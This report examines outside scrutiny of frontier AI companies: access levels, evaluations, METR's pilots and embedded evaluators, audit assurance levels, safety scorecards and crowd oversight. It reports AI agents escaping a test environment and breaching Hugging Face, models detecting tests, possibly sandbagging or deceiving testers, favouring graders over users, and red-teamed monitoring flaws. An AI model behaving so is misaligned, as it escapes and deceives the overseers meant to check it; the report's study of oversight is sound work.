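# Outside scrutiny of frontier AI companies, and whether citizens, crowds or institutions can replace professional watchdogs

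## Who watches AI companies, and what each watcher can see

External scrutiny of artificial intelligence (AI) is any examination of an AI company's models or conduct by people who do not work for that company. This report covers frontier AI developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of what the public knows about the risks of their models comes from the companies themselves, mainly through system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards, and risk reports, in which the companies argue how large its risks are.

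Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, give two reasons not to rely on those documents alone. A developer may misstate what it knows, as tobacco companies did about their products for some fifty years. It may also not know how its model will behave, because a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can respond in far more ways than one company can test.

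AI companies are hard to check from outside. They can use a model internally before they sell it, and nobody else can test a model that is not on sale unless the company agrees. Companies also keep some information secret. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gave the usual reasons for withholding it. Some could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. These concerns have some basis. Goyal, Cen and Ho note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that even ordinary customer access can let outsiders extract training data or train an imitation of the model. Test results also take expertise to interpret, because a model that fails to explain how to make a weapon may lack the knowledge, may be refusing, or may be concealing what it can do.

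Advocates of scrutiny disagree about who should carry it out. Some want dedicated monitors with inside access to the companies. A dedicated monitor is a person or organisation whose main job is to watch AI developers and who has the expertise to judge what they find. Others prefer many independent watchers working from public information. A third group wants public authorities and the private verifiers they license to do the work.

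### The five tasks of a watchdog

A watchdog has to get information, interpret it, publish it, keep at it over time, and cause a response. These tasks have different requirements, so a watcher can be good at one and useless at another.

Outside investigators may get only limited access to information. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days in OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved.

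Watchers must also be able to interpret the material they obtain. The Hugging Face investigators had so much that they gave a good part of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A clearer example of interpretation comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 assessed the danger from models that automate research and development, drawing partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR held that the survey offered little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, though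 a lay reader could have found the same survey reassuring.

AI companies often have a redaction right, a contractual right to remove material from an outside assessor's report before it is published. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract, seen by its reporters, whose wording can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. An evaluator bound by such a contract may know a great deal that the public never learns.

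Outside reviews need to be repeated because their findings go out of date quickly. The METR review just described covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but not Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model. METR lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, which is roughly how often such reviews are needed.

Watchers' responses vary in severity. After its review, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version of the report. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

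Replacing a professional watchdog means doing all five tasks about as well as the professional does, while supplementing one means doing only some of them. Anderljung and colleagues point out that users discovered many capabilities of earlier models only after release. This helped with getting information, but it does not show that users could have judged how dangerous those capabilities were or made anyone withdraw a model.

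### From the released product to internal records

An outsider's access level is how much non-public material they may see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) rank the possible levels in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

At the lowest level of access, outsiders can use only the released product. This requires little of the company, but safeguards can hide the model's capabilities, and query limits may leave too few results for sound statistics. Outsiders also can't find anything until the public already has the model.

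In this scheme, black-box access lets evaluators put questions to a model before release and study its answers. The company may also show them the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before answering, or give them a version without the training that makes it refuse requests. Grey-box access lets evaluators see part of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to each possible next word or some of its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. White-box access lets them see and alter the model's full internal state, which makes it easier to find dangerous abilities that their questions did not reveal, but also makes the design easier to steal.

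All of this concerns the model, but many questions about a company's conduct depend on other information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls access to source code, training data and the results of internal tests "outside-the-box" access. The most extensive arrangement so far is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee.

The terms for levels of access have no settled meanings. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating accidents, uses "grey-box access" to mean usage logs, prompts and records of an agent's actions, but none of the model's internals. An evaluator with "grey-box access" might therefore have activations but no logs, or the reverse. According to the same paper, a regulator called in after an incident typically starts with black-box access, which is less than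 anyone else has.

Companies can also limit how much background information and time evaluators get, which Charnock and colleagues treat as separate parts of access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary rulebook for developers, suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

How much an auditor gains from more access depends on the question. When Goyal and colleagues simulated audits, seeing the model's internals was decisive for catching a developer who passed off false responses as the model's own. For measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, the number of queries and the auditor's computing power mattered more. Outsiders who can't see the internals can therefore still answer some questions, but the developer usually decides which ones, because it controls access to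 anything beyond the released product.

### What an evaluation can establish

The basic tool for scrutinising AI companies is the evaluation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes how researchers give an AI system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether a model can break into a computer network, while others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned, or examine the company's safety procedures. If a model proves capable of hacking, the developer might train it to refuse such requests from the general public, or postpone the release.

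A test result may not hold in real use, partly because evaluators can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and what they find depends on how skilfully they prompt. The company may also keep altering the model after evaluators receive their copy, and customers connect the finished product to tools and data that the test did not include. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford University, told NPR that results vary more when evaluators study a system of several interacting agents rather than a single model.

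A model may also detect that it is being tested and adjust its behaviour, without any engineer having planned it. Volkswagen did something similar by design when it built cars that met emissions limits only while regulators were measuring. Anderljung and colleagues used that case in 2023 to warn against fixed, predictable tests. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that the field is losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where they believe nobody is watching.

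Evaluations are still useful, and Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a non-profit research group, counts them among the best evidence the industry has. A well-run test can show that a model is able to break into a network, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't, especially if the test was short or the testers had limited access to the model.

### The watchers compared

Evaluators are only part of the field. Eight kinds of watcher share the work, on very unequal terms.

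| Watcher | What it can usually see | Who pays | What it can make a company do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit evaluators, such as METR and SecureBio | Whatever the agreement allows, from pre-release queries to internal systems | Mainly donors; companies may supply free use of models | Nothing by right; it can publish criticism within the agreed terms |
| Commercial evaluators, such as Accenture's AI business Faculty | Whatever the agreement allows | Often the company under review | Nothing by right |
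| Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute | Unreleased models, if the developer agrees | Taxpayers | Usually nothing by right; it can alert ministers |
| Scorecard makers | Published documents and any answers companies volunteer | Mostly donors | Defend or improve a poor grade, if the company cares about it |
| Journalists | The public record, confidential sources, leaked documents | Readers, advertisers, donors | Explain itself in public |
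| Employees who speak out | The systems and conversations their job exposes them to | The company, until they leave | Nothing by right; they can set off inquiries by others |
| Users and volunteers | The released product | Themselves, for the most part | Fix a flaw, if it chooses to; they can also take their custom elsewhere |
| Regulators and prosecutors | What the law lets them demand | Taxpayers | Hand over records, pay penalties, answer in court |

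As the last column shows, only regulators and prosecutors can compel anything, and even their powers depend on how a legislature has written the rules. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but it defines these so narrowly that the Hugging Face breach did not have to be reported, as Goyal and colleagues explain. Companies can refuse access to a government institute that lacks such powers. Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

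Funding is less straightforward than the column suggests. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, but companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. METR has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

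Employees see more than any other watcher, but they also risk the most. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which is a concern for evaluators who depend on candid staff, whichever account is right. Volunteers who probe released products also face legal risk, and speakers at a workshop described by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, asked for legal protection for them.

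### From informal pilots to signed agreements

Organised scrutiny of frontier models dates largely from 2023. Britain set up a Frontier AI Taskforce with £100 million, fifteen companies signed White House commitments that called for outside experts to attack their models to find flaws (red-teaming), and the European Parliament proposed a role for independent experts in testing. Anderljung and colleagues summarised the requirements for such scrutiny in six criteria, called ASPIRE: access to models and to information about them; a searching attitude, since companies can game a checklist; proportionality, so that riskier models get closer examination; independence from the developer in selection, pay, scope and publication; resources, including time; and expertise. Practice fell well short of these criteria. METR, known as ARC Evals until December 2023, had worked with early versions of GPT-4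 and Claude, which some observers took for oversight. METR publicly corrected them, stating that it had not audited either model. The projects were informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements, and METR had neither a right nor a duty to tell outsiders what it found. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, because its testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never had the version that OpenAI released.

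Access has improved considerably since then. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and review non-public evidence about the control of agents. The companies could decide which of that evidence became public, but had no editorial control over the report. Governments have also become involved, though only lightly. Six large technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026, and on 3 December they committed to hiring an external auditor by the end of the month, according to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

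Outside watchdogs have a mixed record on resources. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, a large sum for a small non-profit, but the time available for outside testing has shrunk. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues asked for at least six months of outside scrutiny before a frontier model's release. NPR reported that SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, agreed with OpenAI on five business days for the Astra model in 2026 but received four, and cut down its assessment to fit.

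Independence is still the weakest of the six. The field consists of a few dozen organisations, and people with the right expertise have often worked alongside those they assess. Developers choose which organisations evaluate them and largely set the terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said developers "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and to fix how extensive they must be.

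## The case for expert evaluators with inside access

Supporters of expert evaluators accept most of these complaints, but they would rather give evaluators better terms than replace them. They argue that judging whether a frontier developer is being careful requires information from its unreleased models, internal records and staff. Some of that information has to stay secret, and most people could not interpret the rest. The public therefore has to rely on specialists to examine it and report their conclusions, much as investors rely on accountants to examine books they will never read.

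The fullest statement of this view is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors published in January 2026. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they are partly arguing for a larger role for their own profession. The paper defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous third-party check that verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, such as whether it ran a test it described. The audit also measures the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, such as the law or the company's own safety policy. Both parts require deep, secure access to non-public information, so even a careful scorecard compiled from published documents is not an audit in this sense.

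### Why publication is not enough

The paper says companies could and should publish more than they do. But it argues that readers can rarely tell from a published test result the exact conditions of the test, whether the result carries over to real use, or whether the company softened or left out bad results.

According to the paper, this problem is likely to grow. Companies may keep their most dangerous systems in-house or give them only to selected customers, so outsiders will learn less from the public product. They may also publish less about risks, because criminals could use the details to get around safeguards. Systems in which several models work together are harder to understand from their final output, and more capable models may deceive their testers or do badly on purpose.

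A separate argument is that outsiders may examine one part of a company and draw a wrong conclusion about the whole, which the paper calls an "abstraction error." An auditor might find the flagship product well controlled and never look at an internal research model with broader permissions. A company might loosen a filter after the test, which changes the risk even though the model is the same. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe in combination. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm as part of an agent that chains many tools together. Finally, a company may guard its public service well but leave its model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, easy to steal. A thief would then have the model without the safeguards that were tested.

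This argument is harder to answer than the one from secrecy. A company could publish every test of its flagship model without readers learning anything about the systems it had not mentioned. Auditors can also overlook those systems if the company decides what they see, so the paper grades audits by how much they take on trust.

### Four levels of assurance

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An AAL-1 audit, which gives "limited assurance", takes a few weeks or months and covers one system. Auditors query several versions of the model, read its chain of thought and switch its safety filters on and off. The company gives them an overview of its safeguards, an organisation chart and written statements on topics such as training. They run their own tests for dangerous capabilities and interview a few key staff. The audit can reveal a dangerous capability that shows up under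 standard methods, or an obvious gap between a policy and the paperwork, but the auditors largely take the company at its word.

The paper counts METR's October 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models among the first audits at this level. METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. It tried to mark where its conclusions rested on this private evidence.

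AAL-2, or "moderate assurance", takes months at least and extends to the company's practices. Auditors see some of the models' internal workings, samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company used its computing power, and information on past incidents. They also read the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. They repeat some of the company's tests to check whether it ran them as described, and confirm that the model they are testing is the one customers use. This audit can expose negligence and cherry-picked results, but the auditors still have to assume that the samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

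At AAL-3, "high assurance", the lead auditor stays for several years and may examine any system, process or decision. Auditors have full access to all models, monitor them continuously and follow major decisions as the company makes them. They also keep detailed records of computing power, so a large secret training run would show up as a gap in the records. Someone other than the company has to pay for the audit. The audit should catch most concealment, though not a deception sophisticated enough to compromise the monitoring equipment.

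At AAL-4, "very high assurance", inspectors assume that the company may be trying to cheat. Several independently chosen teams inspect facilities at short notice, check logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, and take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering. Whistleblowers can earn bounties for reporting hidden computing power. The paper borrows this standard from arms control and suggests the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

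| Level | Length | Rough cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

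The paper calls its cost estimates very uncertain. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced companies. Audits at either level can detect honest errors but are much less likely to detect fraud. So even by its supporters' account, the auditing available in 2026 can give the public little protection against a developer that lies to its auditors. As a partial remedy, the paper proposes that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion whenever a company refuses access without a good reason, as auditors in other fields do.

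More access also means more people hold the company's secrets. The paper points out that companies already share sensitive material with financial auditors and potential buyers, often through specially cleared teams working on controlled premises. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Attackers still target evaluators. METR's *Updates* disclose that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its infrastructure, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

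### A pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out of the early-2026 pilot in which four rival companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave METR inside access. It examines the AI agents that the companies were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR assessed each company as a whole and did not time its assessments to product releases.

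Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and confidential information about how it used and monitored AI and how quickly the technology was progressing. METR also used its own tests, public research and the results of an earlier exercise at Anthropic, in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the company's systems for monitoring its agents. It then wrote a private report for each company, and a public one once the companies had cleared the confidential facts it would use. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small operations without human permission, but could not have made those operations robust against serious efforts to stop them.

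Nobody outside could have reached that conclusion from the released products, because it concerned internal models and the controls around them. The editorial terms were also better than before. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit reports for approval, but this time the companies only saw a draft, a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response.

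The pilot also had serious weaknesses, which METR itself describes. A company could withdraw for any reason before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not announce the withdrawal. Readers therefore know that four companies finished, but not whether any others withdrew. METR explicitly mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Because it needed good working relationships with the companies, it disputed only the redactions it thought important and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment.

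METR stands by its conclusions, and none of this shows that they are wrong. But a customer or regulator who wanted to know which of the four companies was least careful would learn little from the report. METR wants later assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

The most extensive access so far is at Anthropic. In a September 2026 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators, and on 15 October the company announced that six METR employees now had company hardware, office space and access to its internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that this access is roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that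 Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, the dangers from models that pursue aims their developers did not intend.

Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models stay off limits. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly disagree with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. This improves on the spring pilot, because readers can at least learn that a dispute exists.

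METR's position is unusual even at Anthropic, which is setting up three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still redact their reports, and they can challenge the redactions in public.
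- The top tier adds access close to an employee's, with similar rights to publish. METR was the only evaluator in it when Anthropic made the announcement.

Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after its review. A new evaluator thus starts with the least independence and depends on the company to grant it more, which gives it a reason to be agreeable. Anthropic explained, according to Reuters, that new evaluators first have to learn how its models work and establish a working relationship.

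METR had published its own terms on 14 October, the day before the announcement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. According to Mother Jones, it also said that evaluators running independent experiments on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions. Anthropic's terms meet the request for openness about redactions, but its refusal to reveal model architecture may conflict with access to training code, which would normally show how a model is built.

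Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. An inspector who is there every day can follow up a chance remark, see a decision before the company tidies up the record of it, and notice when practice drifts from policy. Visitors with seven agreed questions, like the investigators of the Hugging Face breach, are much less likely to do so. But bank inspectors work for a public authority and banks have to admit them, whereas METR has access because Anthropic invited it.

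### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI had worked with outside testers for years before it gave any of them this much access. OpenAI says that since GPT-4 it has supported independent evaluations of early model versions before release, and that for GPT-5 these covered subjects such as deception, laboratory planning and hacking. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to embed evaluators with employee-level access. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations, each on different terms.

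| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, during training, testing and internal use | OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, and selects the staff Apollo may speak to |
| METR | Internal models, with access and resources agreed with OpenAI | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
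| Transluce | Models, safety documents and researchers | Only those that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | Training runs and undesired behaviour, using its own software for studying models' internals | "Deep access", which the announcement does not define |

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, is the clearest example of what such access is for. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months. They want to find out whether training rewards models for subverting their controls, whether tests can provoke that behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models itself, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. The two organisations had already found in joint work that, as training goes on, models can come to favour the preferences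 of whatever grades them over their users' instructions. An evaluator who tests only the finished model can't observe this change. OpenAI also agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

Goodfire's role looks different because it plans not only to monitor training but also to help fix undesired behaviour and improve the models' alignment. That may be useful to OpenAI, but it is closer to a supplier's job than an inspector's.

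Critics doubt that the agreements fulfil Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on his blog about AI, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners and notes that OpenAI made the agreements voluntarily, but argues that they give evaluators less access than employees have. He also observes that OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge.

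Four months inside the company would be long enough for an audit at assurance level AAL-2. However, an auditor at that level has to assume that the people and records it samples are typical, which is hard when the company selects the staff. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closer to AAL-3 but falls short because METR cannot access some areas.

UA.News reports that the accord's other signatories, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, have also agreed to independent evaluations. Google and Meta had already given METR access to internal models for the spring pilot.

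### Six people and a whole company

The agreement between Anthropic and METR quickly drew the objection that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says the comparison with banking counts against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Evaluators with employee-level access also have as much to read as an employee, and a small team that must also design its own tests will spend most of its time keeping up. In Krell's experience of large security audits, two auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, and the rest goes unexamined.

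Krell's firm works in the same business, but the Hugging Face investigators relied on AI agents, which supports his point about volume. One of the three investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output often left out key details or was wrong, according to Mother Jones.

Supporters reply that this is a beginning. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls embedding a good first step, but warns that it may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Krell takes a similar view, preferring the arrangement to none and wanting Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable.

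The objection has less force when a small team finds problems than when it finds none. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had discovered a number of new vulnerabilities. The METR employee who attacked Anthropic's monitoring had also found several. Those weaknesses were real even if the testers missed many others. A clean report from six people would be much weaker evidence, because it could mean either that the company is careful or that the problems were in files nobody had time to open.

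The growth of embedded teams depends on the size of the evaluation sector, which has far more money than it did. In 2024 the Audacious Project, which pools money from large donors, raised about $38 million for METR and the research organisation RAND to work on detecting dangerous capabilities. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts METR's share at about $17 million. In 2026 METR secured commitments of around $71 million, more than four times that share. METR says its supporters include foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute, and that it does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

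Other AI research groups have benefited too. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI's progress and doesn't station evaluators in companies, lists a $22.7 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Coefficient Giving's main grant to Epoch AI in April 2025 was $8.5 million.

Staff are probably scarcer than money. If a high-assurance audit costs several million dollars a year, as the January paper estimates, METR's new commitments could pay for audits of several companies over several years. But its website lists only 27 technical staff besides its leadership. Teams of six at four companies would occupy 24 of them and leave three to develop new tests and investigate incidents. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that a lead auditor could bring in specialists from other organisations, and that the field should set up an accreditation programme for auditors. It prefers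 private auditors under public oversight partly because most governments struggle to recruit and keep people with these skills. But private evaluators hire from the same small pool, and compete for these people with the companies they assess.

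## The case for many independent watchers

A few dozen specialist organisations cannot examine everything AI companies do. Some advocates of scrutiny would rather spread the work among academics, campaigners, security researchers and ordinary users, who rely mostly on public information and can start without any company's permission.

Proponents argue that many watchers are harder to capture or defund than a few. A company that tires of an embedded evaluator can let the agreement lapse, but it can't stop people from reading its documents or using its product. If it hires one critic, the others can continue their work, and no single donor could shut down the whole field by withdrawing its funding.

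Many watchers can also cover more uses than any expert team. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI* that billions of people use general-purpose AI, sometimes in settings the developer never considered. Outside researchers and users know about more subjects, and together they can test more and work faster.

Finally, watchers drawn from the public are accountable to it. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, observe that researchers working on "democratic" AI mostly consult people only while a model is under development. They compare this to a government that holds one election and never listens again. They argue that people affected by an AI system need a way to object once it is in use, and that its operators have a duty to listen.

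### A layered system

Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* builds on these ideas by proposing several layers of scrutiny independent of companies and governments: oversight boards, civil-society watchdogs, academic laboratories and "user councils". Its author is a founding member of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on its platforms. The author distrusts companies because they drop their own rules when competitors get ahead, and cites Anthropic, which in February 2026 removed a pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The author also argues that governments overreach, as when Gabon suspended Facebook and TikTok.

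The Oversight Board is the model for the top layer. Its 21 members come from every continent, and its rulings on individual cases bind Meta. For example, Meta restored an anti-scam video posted by Taiwanese authorities after the Board overruled its removal. The Board's broader recommendations are not binding, but it publishes an assessment of how Meta responds to them. The author concedes that Meta chose many of the Board's first members and is still the only contributor to the trust that funds it.

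An AI oversight body should avoid both problems, according to the article. It would choose its own members from open nominations worldwide, and its money could come from an industry-wide fund. It would also issue guidance on emerging risks instead of waiting for cases. However, under the article's proposal, companies would set up such bodies themselves, so the only layer with binding powers would still depend on their consent. The other layers don't need that consent, and several already exist.

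### Company scorecards

A scorecard turns scattered documents about several companies into grades that non-specialists can compare. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies in the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Most of it came from company publications. The rest came from news reports, results on outside safety benchmarks and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew, deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the domains, using the American scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is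 0. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
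| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The industry was weakest in existential safety, which means readiness for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. The letter grades can exaggerate small differences. For example, OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C, but a score of 2.3 would have kept it at a C+.

Some indicators also reflect the institute's own views. It judges companies partly on whether they answered its survey and whether they endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company could refuse both and still be careful. Mistral, which lets users download and modify its models, came last and did not answer the survey. It told the news agency AFP that the framework did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report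 Warns*. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, replied that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times".

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) addresses the narrower question of how much companies disclose. Foundation models are large models that serve many purposes. The index awards one point for each of 100 possible disclosures, of which 34 concern the resources that went into the model (such as data and computing power), 30 the model itself, and 36 its use and effects.

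The team asks companies to report on all 100 points and researches some of those that refuse. Two researchers score every point separately and discuss any disagreement. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions. Each company then sees its draft score and can correct it or publish more information, which raised scores by about ten points on average.

The 13 companies in the 2025 edition averaged 41 points out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. The average was 58 in 2024, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and the team had made some of the old ones stricter. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes Meta's fall from 60 to 31 as a significant loss of transparency, though the new questions may account for some of it. One clearer case of retreat is AI21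 Labs, an Israeli developer, which disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but withheld both in 2025.

Companies can hire independent watchers as well as embedded ones. Kevin Klyman, one of the index's lead authors, joined Google in October 2025. According to the paper, the team had settled the scores before he joined, and a colleague reviewed his contributions.

### Disclosure and safety

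Critics can object that scorecards reward companies for disclosure rather than safety, so a careless company that publishes a lot may get a better grade than a careful one that publishes little. The two indexes can also disagree about the same company. Wan and colleagues placed DeepSeek in the same middle group as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but the Future of Life Institute gave it a failing grade.

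The Stanford team answers that it never set out to measure safety. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the purpose of measuring transparency is to increase it. There is some evidence that this works. In the 2024 edition, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. But only 7 companies submitted reports in 2025, down from 14 the year before. The largest American developers also ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

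The objection is harder for the Future of Life Institute to answer, because it does claim to grade safety practices. It says it chose indicators for which public evidence could reveal meaningful differences, and some of its grades rest on how models perform in outside tests. But it admits it often can't distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice, and has to assume official reports are true. It doesn't assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose this. A low grade is therefore a reason to question a company, but the grading offers little protection against companies that misreport their own tests.

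### What more judges can add

The usual mathematical argument for crowds is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose a group decides a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company's safeguards are adequate, by majority vote. Each person has the same chance of being right, and one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. If that chance is above 50%, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows.

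If three judges decide independently and each is right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, a little more often than one judge.

For 101 judges, the same calculation adds up the chances of 51, 52 and so on up to 101 correct answers, which total about 98%. On average 60.6 judges will be right, with a standard deviation of about 4.9, so a group with fewer than 51 correct answers is at least two standard deviations below average.

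The theorem also works in reverse. If each of the 101 judges is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. This could happen when people judge a company by its own documents. If a safety report omits the bad results, most readers may reach the wrong conclusion, and with enough readers a wrong majority verdict becomes almost certain.

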